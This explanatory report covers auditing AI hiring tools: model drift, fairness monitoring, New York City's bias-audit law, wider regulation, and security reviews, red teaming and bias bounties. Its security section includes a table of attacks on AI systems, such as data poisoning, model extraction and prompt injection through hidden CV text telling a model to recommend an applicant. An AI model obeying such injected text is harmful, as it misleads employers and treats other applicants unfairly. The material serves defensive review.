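Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering the safety filters, default settings or computing infrastructure. In product drift, the provider retires the model, replaces it or redirects its name to another model. For example, since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in a changelog, but the model's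 answers contain no notice of it.

The cause of GPT-4.1's change is unknown. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output, but no document confirms that this happened here. Facchini did not record in 2025 which model had actually answered, so an unannounced replacement is also possible.

### What persisted and what didn't

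The preference for elite universities persisted as models were replaced. It appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across all five providers, as did a preference for female founders. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six different pitches and found a significant preference for elite universities in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size and form of the preference changed much more. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor did so 33 points more often. But among funded founders, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the new model was fairer. Mistral's successor had a slightly smaller gap in euros than the old model but a much larger Cohen's d, because its amounts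 varied less.

Facchini suggests auditing a provider's whole series of models, since a shared bias may persist each time the provider replaces a model. This could reveal the likely direction of a bias, but not whether a hiring tool has an impact ratio above 0.8. The ratio depends on the size of the bias, so the employer would still have to test the current model.

Facchini examined the public terms and documentation of the five providers and Together AI, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. The notice periods are in documentation that the companies can edit. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in two cases, and in both the company gave half of what it had promised. Enterprise customers may have better terms that are not public.

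Education is not a protected trait, and Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair. Facchini chose it because the effect was large enough to track over time. The evidence on sex and origin is weaker, partly because each combination of the two had only three names and nobody checked how people perceive them. Facchini also tested three of the four successors a year after the models they replaced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of replacement from the effect of time. Most of the hypotheses were developed after Facchini had seen the first two rounds of data. These limits don't weaken the simplest finding, that three of the four audited models were no longer available through the same service within nine months.

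### Statistics that detect drift

The cheapest check is to compare recent applicants with those in the audit. A common statistic for this, the population stability index, sorts people into categories and adds up the following for each one:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and a total above 0.25 means a large one. For group B in the opening example, the total is 0.42. But suppose group B makes up a fifth of all applicants and everyone in group A has recent experience. Across all applicants, the share without recent experience then rises from 4% to 10%, and the total is only 0.06. An employer who looked only at that figure could miss the shift that pushed the tool below the four-fifths rule, so an auditor should calculate drift within each group. Even then, the index can't detect concept drift, because the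 job can change while the applicants look the same.

Another approach is to compare the model's scores between groups. *FairCanary* (2021) treats a widening gap as a sign of unfairness. This needs no outcome data, so a warning can come quickly. But it requires data on group membership, and it can't distinguish bias from a change in the groups' real chances. It would also miss a loss of accuracy for one group if that group's range of scores stayed the same.

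Small weekly changes are hard to distinguish from chance. *KAISEN* uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds them up. Suppose the audit found a gap of 6 percentage points between two groups' selection rates, and the auditor allows another 4 points for ordinary variation. Each week, the chart adds the gap minus 10 points to a running total, which never falls below zero. If the gap rises to 15 points, the total grows by 5 a week and passes an alarm limit of 20 in the fifth week. A lower limit would give an earlier alarm but also more false alarms.

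### Monitors that run continuously

A fairness monitor recalculates a measure as decisions come in and raises an alarm when the measure crosses a limit. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that does this. The user writes a rule, such as a maximum difference between two groups' selection rates, in a short line of code. The tool plots the values over time and marks each violation in red.

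The user also has to choose how far back to look. In the opening example, suppose the monitor has seen 10,000 applicants from group B at the old selection rate and 1,000 at the new one. The impact ratio over the whole history is still 0.89, so the monitor raises no alarm. With a shorter window, the monitor reacts faster but is less reliable. If the window held 100 people from each group and the true ratio were 0.90, the measured ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in six. FairMon can steady its estimates when data are scarce by pulling them towards a value the user expects, but this also delays a real alarm.

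Baumeister and colleagues tried the tool on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions, which EU law requires large platforms to report. In December 2025, automated systems made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. An audit of only Sunday's decisions would have missed the difference between the languages. The researchers suggest that staffing might explain it, though the data can't confirm this.

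### When outcomes arrive late

A monitor can calculate selection rates immediately, but it needs outcomes to calculate error rates and predictive values. FairMon's other example uses the COMPAS reoffending scores, where the rule checks whether someone reoffended within two years. If the tool became less fair today, a monitor would need two years to calculate complete error rates for the people scored today. All four language models in Facchini's first round will have been discontinued or removed from the service Facchini used within 16 months of that round. If the outcome took two years to observe, the models' owners would learn how fair they had been only after replacing them.

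Early outcomes can overstate reoffending, because people who reoffend quickly appear in the records first. ProPublica's COMPAS data overstated it for a similar reason. A safer method is to compare people over the same length of follow-up, for example by counting new arrests within three months among everyone followed for at least that long. This gives an earlier warning but misses any unfairness that appears only later.

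In hospitals, outcomes may arrive within days, but treatment may already have changed them. A hospital could withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them, but this could harm those patients. Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 flagged patients had a bad outcome and the alerts prevented 20 more, so the corrected predictive value is 40%.

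This correction worked well in simulations, where the uncorrected predictive value was off by about 65% in some cases. In practice, the hospital would need a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works. No statistical test can confirm that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit Epic's sepsis model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes.

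A practical approach for a hiring tool is to monitor selection rates and scores every week, and to use error rates, which take longer to measure, to check an older version of the model. If the employer keeps a log of model versions, it can match each later outcome to the version that scored the candidate.

### Records of versions and repeated tests

For a language model, Facchini recommends recording the model name requested, the model that answered, and the exact prompt and settings. If a provider offers a fixed version, the employer should use it. These records make it easy to spot a documented replacement, but they may not reveal version drift. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the recorded model name stayed the same.

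An employer can detect changes like this by regularly submitting a fixed set of test applications. This also helps to identify the cause. In the opening example, the tool would answer the test applications as before while the live impact ratio fell, which would point to a change in the applicants. If the test answers changed, the cause would be the model or the way the provider runs it. The employer would need to submit each application many times, since answers also vary by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite effect rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run.

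An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes, so no vendor can replace it without notice. But the applicants and the job can still change.

### Deciding when to audit again

Laws mostly require new audits at set times or when the system changes. New York City, for example, requires a yearly audit of hiring tools, and the EU requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Liu points out that none of the rules compared in the study requires a new audit when the market changes. The EU requires providers to keep collecting performance data, but doesn't specify what should trigger a review.

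The triggers for a new audit can be simple. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan that calls for a quarterly review of each group's results. The hospital must also validate the model again if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. Facchini would add a provider's retirement notice, a redirected model name or a change in the technical fingerprint that some providers attach to answers. For the hiring tool, a new recruitment website, job description or threshold should also count.

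Triggers work only for changes somebody thought to watch for. An AUC limit for all patients could miss a decline in a small group, and a retirement notice can't help if the provider changes the model without one. A maximum interval between audits is therefore still useful, with any trigger bringing the next audit forward. The right interval depends on how fast things change. For a tool built on a commercial language model, a year is too long to rely on the audit alone, since three of Facchini's four models didn't last that long.

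## What have legally required bias audits achieved?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to enforce a law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law, Local Law 144, is probably the best-studied of its kind, and most of the evidence is discouraging. Few employers have published an audit, many published audits lack data on large numbers of applicants, and researchers can't tell whether the law has made hiring fairer.

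### What New York City requires

The law applies when an employer uses an automated tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, for a job based at a New York office at least part of the time. A fully remote job counts if it is associated with a New York office. Searching a database for people to invite to apply doesn't count, because those people haven't applied yet. The employer has to make sure the audit happens, even if a vendor built the tool.

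Coverage also depends on how much the employer relies on the tool. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a tool if its score gets 40% of the weight and two other criteria get 30% each. If an interview gets 45% and the score gets 40%, the law does not cover the tool, even though the score has the same weight as before.

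An auditor who doesn't work for the employer or vendor, and has no financial interest in either, must examine the tool every year. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The median may be far from the threshold the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

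The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the rates for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also tell applicants about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. The DCWP's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure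 and keep using the tool. The figure is based on only 12 women, three of whom scored above the median, and one more high score would have raised it to 0.44.

### What employers published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, but not all of that software makes decisions that the law would cover.

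The audits often left out basic facts. In 62% of them, the researchers could not identify the job, and in 86% they could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires its disclosure. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1. The city's definition compares each group with the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1, and these auditors must have used a different group for comparison.

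At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with earlier research, which found that 96% of published ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit in the city's format has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

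### How missing data can turn a pass into a fail

Of the audits in the sample, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. The city requires auditors to count these people but not to report how many of them the tool selected. It also forbids auditors to infer anyone's race or sex. That ban is defensible because guesses from names and addresses can badly distort estimates of racial gaps, but it leaves auditors with no way to fill in the missing data.

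In the other worked example in the city's rule, employers selected 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The calculation excludes another 250 people because their race or sex is unknown. The table shows how the ratio would change if some of them were Black and the White rate stayed the same.

| Assumption about the 250 people | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
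|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 44% | 0.84 for Black applicants |
| 50 were Black applicants, all rejected | 39% | 0.75 for Black applicants |
| All were Black applicants, all rejected | 27% | 0.51 for Black applicants |
| All were Black applicants, all selected | 66% | 0.79 for White applicants |

Just 22 rejected Black applicants among the 250 missing people would bring the ratio below 0.8. If all 250 were Black and successful, White applicants would instead have the low ratio.

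Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits like these for the real audits. In the worst case, where everyone missing belonged to the group in question and was rejected, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure was 28%. Many of the published passes therefore depend on people the auditor didn't count, though neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools actually fail.

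A small change to the rules would help. If the auditor in the city's example also had to report that employers selected 120 of the 250, readers would know that at most 130 of them were rejected Black applicants. The lowest possible ratio would then be 0.63 instead of 0.51.

### Other people's data, and invented data

An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many employers only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The other employers may hire for different jobs and set different thresholds. The audit on a company's website may therefore contain very little of that company's data, and readers usually can't tell how much. Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics showed that pooling can also hide adverse impact in particular jobs.

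Gerchick and colleagues found audits on different employers' websites with many identical results. Reports on HireVue tools posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legal, since the rules allow employers to pool data. But a job seeker comparing JetBlue's report with Pfizer's would think they were separate audits.

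If an employer has too little data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The city has no standard for test data and has never defined "statistically significant". About 16% of the reports used test data, and the source of the data in another 9% was unclear. In one case, the auditor created applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't reflect how a tool treats anyone, and in a large enough sample they make every group look equal. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

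The city could have avoided such poor test data by requiring auditors to run realistic applications through the tool, as in a correspondence audit.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers argue that nobody outside the companies can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers where the students found no audit report were breaking the law.

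An employer with no audit on its website might not use a tool the law covers, or might use one but give its score slightly less weight than an interview. It might still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or never have heard of the law. It might also have had the audit done, disliked the result and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

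Employers had a financial reason not to publish their audit results. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. Publishing a low impact ratio could expose the employer to a discrimination case that costs much more. Employers that do publish therefore probably have better results than the rest, which is another reason not to treat the published ratios as typical of hiring software.

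Gerchick and colleagues later found signs that some employers had stopped publishing audit reports. They had 25 reports from 2023 but could find 2024 versions of only 13. However, some employers may have stopped using the tool, or the researchers may have missed the newer reports.

### What the city did about it

The city could have resolved this uncertainty by asking employers for their records, but it mostly waited for complaints and received very few. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective.

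According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

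The DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about the auditors' independence, the data and the methods. These violations are unproven and one company can have several, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law. The comparison may also understate the city's failure, because it leaves out the much larger number of companies that published no audit.

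The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 issues. Its reply is unconvincing because a complaints system that loses most of its calls would produce little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

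The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money and staff, and a new division for research and analytics. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them, though it also describes the department's early focus as pricing and subscriptions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Through *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. It is not yet clear whether any of this will lead to fines under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement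 action when they published in 2025.

### Other states chose notices

Few other US governments have copied New York's audit requirement. Colorado came closest to imposing broader duties. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess the impact of systems used for important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other necessities. On 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that removed them.

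Colorado's replacement law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a company must tell people when it uses an automated system that materially influences an important decision. The company must give anyone who is turned down an explanation within 30 days. They can correct wrong information and ask for a human to reconsider, where this is "commercially reasonable". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually have 60 days to fix a violation first.

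These rights could help an applicant whose record contains a mistake, but they are a poor substitute for testing. A rejected woman would learn why the tool rejected her, but not whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, also objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems.

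Connecticut made a similar choice. Its law borrows from New York's but replaces the audit with notices to applicants and employees from October 2027, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The law still gives employers some reason to test, because courts can consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment. It also requires employers to tell staff when they use AI, but in June the state postponed the detailed rules on those notices.

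California has done more to encourage testing and regulate auditors. Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions, require employers to keep related records for four years, and make anti-bias testing relevant to a legal defence. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that state regulators are paying more attention to these tools.

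Governor Gavin Newsom then signed two bills on independent assessment on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Senate Bill 813 sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. Its sponsor's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents it mainly as a response to the dangers of advanced AI. The registry may matter more for bias audits than Senate Bill 813, since New York has no list of approved auditors.

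### Delay in Europe and retreat in Washington

The EU's AI Act classes most hiring tools as high-risk. Their providers will have to examine training data for bias and meet standards of accuracy and security. They will generally assess their own compliance, which is closer to a first-party audit than to New York's model. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU therefore has no results to compare with New York's.

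The US federal government has moved against disparate impact, the legal idea behind most bias audits. An executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its lending regulation. The AI company xAI sued Colorado over its original law, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The order did not repeal the statute that lets workers bring disparate impact cases themselves, so an employer that publishes a low impact ratio still takes a legal risk.

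The White House has asked AI companies for a different kind of audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They are doing so to carry out a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the details of what the auditors will check are not yet settled. As announced, the audits will cover how the companies manage safety, which is unlikely to include bias in the hiring tools that employers build on their models.

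### Do weak audits give false assurance?

Critics of Local Law 144 argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it makes an untested system look safe. The law has never required employers to prove that their software is free from racial and gender bias, although some news reports said it would when it took effect.

Some vendors and auditors have presented audit results favorably despite limited or missing data. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that marked every result green although the audit used only test data. One vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although most applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

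These examples show that companies make misleading claims about their audits. Nobody seems to have measured how many employers or applicants believe these claims, so the size of the harm is unknown. The risk is probably greatest for employers buying a tool, since a clean audit gives them a reason not to run their own tests.

Businesses complain instead that mandates cost too much for what they achieve. Polis called Colorado's original law a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it in 2024. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), even Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, calls the first one "pretty aggressive". New York's experience partly supports the complaint, since employers there have paid for audits from which applicants often learn almost nothing.

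A commenter on New York's draft rules also objected to the choice of measure, arguing in the DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the audit treats any difference in group scores as bias. A difference can reflect real differences in relevant skills, and an impact ratio can't distinguish these from bias. That is a fair reason not to treat a low ratio as proof of bias, but the ratio is still worth calculating. A low one gives an employer a reason to check whether the tool really predicts good work, which it might otherwise never do.

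Supporters of mandates can reply that published audits at least give outsiders a record to check, which they don't have when a company tests its tool privately or not at all. Gerchick's team could find the random scores, the copied results and the impossible ratios only because the law had made employers publish them. The DCWP took the 32 companies it reviewed from lists compiled by outside researchers.

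The record of published audits is easily lost, however. Employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had saved a copy. The record also has no baseline from before the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The record is therefore good enough to justify publishing audits, but it doesn't show that New York's law works.

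### Which design choices the evidence favours

The clearest improvement would be a public registry of audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, in a standard machine-readable format, and that the agency keep old versions. This would add little work for employers, who already have to produce the audit, and would save researchers and regulators from searching hundreds of websites.

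A registry alone would not solve null compliance, because an employer that considers itself exempt would still file nothing. The law could require every large employer that uses hiring software to file a short declaration, with a reason for any exemption it claims. An agency could then check a sample of those claims. If the law covered any tool that affects which candidates advance, whatever its weight in the decision, employers would have less room to argue that a tool is exempt.

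Vendors should have duties too, because employers usually lease these tools and, according to Wright and colleagues, neither employers nor their auditors can normally see the training data or how the software works. Colorado's new law requires developers to give their customers documents on a system's training data, limitations and proper use. An audit law could also require developers to provide the records an auditor needs.

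The audit should use the employer's own data and thresholds when there are enough applicants, with separate results for each type of job. If there are too few, pooled data are better than random numbers, but the auditor should state what share came from that employer. Auditors should also report the outcomes of applicants whose group is unknown and the range of possible impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues would also include traits such as age and disability, which is desirable but would create more small groups and more missing data.

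The evidence for a fixed pass mark is weaker. A rule that banned any tool with a ratio below 0.8 would ban many tools because of results for a handful of people, as with the 12 Asian women in the city's example. It would also give employers a stronger reason to choose data that makes their tools look fair. Requiring an investigation and a published explanation of any low ratio seems better, along with agreed definitions of what counts as passing an audit.

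Enforcement probably matters more than any of these details. Interviews by Black and colleagues suggest that US lenders tested regularly largely because of government examiners. New York could look for violations itself but rarely did. A modest audit law with a few competent inspectors would probably achieve more than a detailed one that relies on job applicants to notice violations they cannot see.

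## How does a security review work, and have its methods been used to find bias?

New York City mostly waited for job applicants to complain about hiring tools whose workings they couldn't see. Software companies often learn about security flaws more reliably, by inviting skilled outsiders to attack their products and paying them for the flaws they find. Since 2021, a few organisations have tried the same approach to find bias.

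### Reviewing the hiring tool

If the employer orders a security review of its hiring tool, the reviewer first lists the assets, the things worth protecting. These include applicants' personal data, the model, its training records, and the scores, which are useful only if nobody can tamper with them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the value of each AI asset and the chance of an attack on it before testing.

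The reviewer then writes the threat model. An applicant can upload a CV and wants a higher score. A rival vendor could open an account and try to copy the model. A criminal might want personal data to sell, and someone working for the vendor could alter the training records. This list determines what the reviewer tests. If it named only criminals, the reviewer might not check whether applicants can cheat. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research showing that most AI experts fail to consider threats from insiders.

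Before testing, the reviewer and the employer agree on rules of engagement: which systems the testers may attack, when, and what they must do if they come across real applications. The safest target is a copy of the tool that contains invented applicants. The main attacks on AI systems fall into five classes.

| Attack | How it works | What it could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Small changes to an input cause the model to make a mistake | A reworded CV gets a much higher score for the same qualifications |
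| Poisoned training data | Someone adds or changes training records so that the model learns the wrong lesson | The model favours graduates of one college |
| Model extraction | Someone collects enough of the model's answers to build a copy | A rival sells the copy |
| Extraction of personal data | The model's answers reveal information about people in its training data | An outsider learns that someone once applied |
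| Injected instructions (prompt injection) | A language model treats text in a document as a command | Hidden text in a CV tells the model to recommend the applicant |

Some of these attacks can also change how a tool treats whole groups of people. The reviewer should test the ordinary software too, because attackers look for the weakest part of a system, as Sinha and colleagues point out. A criminal would probably rather break into a badly protected database of applications than extract the same information from the model.

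The reviewer rates the severity of each flaw and reports it with enough detail for the owner to reproduce it. After the owner fixes the flaws, the reviewer repeats the attacks and tries variations on them, since a filter that blocks one hidden sentence may miss a reworded one. The second test should also check whether the fix has caused new problems, such as rejecting harmless CVs.

### Scoring, numbering and disclosing flaws

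Reviewers often rate a flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much it would harm confidentiality (by exposing data), integrity (by allowing data to be changed) and availability (by stopping the system from working).

Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet easily read every application. Under CVSS 3.1 it would score 7.5, which is high. If the attacker first had to log in as an applicant, it would score 6.5, which is medium. A tool that rejects good female applicants more often than good male ones would score 0, because nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything. A security team that sorts its work by CVSS score would therefore put this bias last.

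A flaw in a product that many people use can also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number in a public catalogue that lets everyone confirm they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and has a CVSS score of 10. A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists general types of weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating AI flaws that have no known fix as types, like those in the CWE, and recording each product's version of the flaw separately.

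In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's owner, and the two agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days later. This gives the owner time to write a patch (a small software change that removes the flaw) before criminals learn about the flaw. The deadline also discourages the owner from ignoring the report.

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue in *Securing AI* that this process works less well for AI. A programmer can often correct ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data. In one competition to protect image-recognition software from altered pictures, the winning entry reduced accuracy from 79% to 62% and still failed against more than half of the alterations. OpenAI once left a known bug in its GPT-3 model because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Lohn and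 Hoffman conclude that disclosure should do more to inform a system's users, who may have to protect themselves. The same reasoning applies to bias. An employer that knows its vendor can't quickly remove a bias can stop using the score or have people check the affected applications.

A bug bounty adds a reward to this process. A company publishes a list of the products and flaws it will pay for, and usually pays only the first person to report each flaw. Hundreds of organisations run bounties, many through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which receive the reports and handle the payments.

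### Red teaming

Bounty hunters mostly choose their own methods, whereas a red team simulates an adversary in an organised campaign. The name comes from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. Majumdar and colleagues describe how the US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using independent teams to attack classified systems and find their weaknesses.

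AI companies now use the term "red teaming" more loosely, for almost any attempt to provoke bad behaviour from a model. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that AI red teams should look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also lists bias as an area to test, particularly in decisions about hiring, education and credit.

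An OpenAI campaign has four main steps. The company chooses testers to suit its open questions and threat models, then decides which version of the model they will use. It gives them instructions, a way to query the model and a format for recording results. Finally, staff analyse the results and turn some into tests they can repeat on later models.

Which version of a model is tested matters for bias as well as security. Testing an early model without safety measures can reveal problems while there is still time to change the training, but that model may behave differently from the one users later see. Ahmad and colleagues note that only tests after release fully represent the product in use, but by then people may already have been harmed.

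AI red teaming and security red teaming have overlapped little. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a preparatory stage for agreeing terms or a scan of the surrounding software, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Teams may do more than they publish, but a hiring tool could apparently pass both kinds of test without anyone checking how its model works with its other software.

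### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter, now X, held the first known bias bounty in 2021. Users had complained the year before of racial bias in the software that cropped photographs for previews. The software used a model to predict which part of a picture people would look at first. Twitter tested the model and confirmed that it did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021, it began showing ordinary photographs uncropped on phones.

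Twitter then shared the model and its code, and asked outsiders to find harms that its own tests had missed. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), entrants had from 30 July to 6 August to take part. Prizes totalled $7,000, including $3,500 for first place. Judges gave more points for unintended harms than for harms that required a doctored picture. They adjusted the points for factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence.

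Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the five winning entries:

- First place showed that the model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces.
- Second place found that the model rarely picked out white-haired people in group photographs, and also studied pictures that included people with disabilities.
- Third place found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes.
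- The entry judged most innovative found a preference for emojis with lighter skin.
- The entry judged most generalisable showed that adding a border to a picture could prevent the cropping.

The last of these is closer to a security finding than a bias finding, since it shows how a user could defeat the software. The others show the benefit of inviting outsiders. Public complaints had focused on race, and Twitter's earlier work had not covered age, disability or Arabic script in this way, but outsiders found these problems in only a week.

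The contest had less effect on the product, since Twitter had already begun to abandon automatic cropping. The company said it would use the scoring system in its risk assessments, and it encouraged other organisations to do the same. Its security team did not run the contest, and the ordinary security bounty programme would still have closed any bias report as "Not Applicable". According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), X has held no public bias bounty since.

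Critics thought Twitter had chosen an easy target. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* calls the cropping software relatively unimportant and points out that anyone could already have tested it by posting pictures from a dummy account. Opening the system that selects posts or matches users to advertisements would have been a bigger step. The prizes were also small, and about 25 entrants received nothing.

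### The Algorithmic Justice League's study

In January 2022, the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by *Gender Shades* co-author Joy Buolamwini, published the most detailed study of whether bug bounties suit harms such as bias. For *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, Kenway, François and colleagues interviewed people who run security bounties and examined Twitter's contest. They found that a few companies had already extended bounties beyond security. Rockstar Games, for example, accepted reports of systematic errors in software that flags players for cheating.

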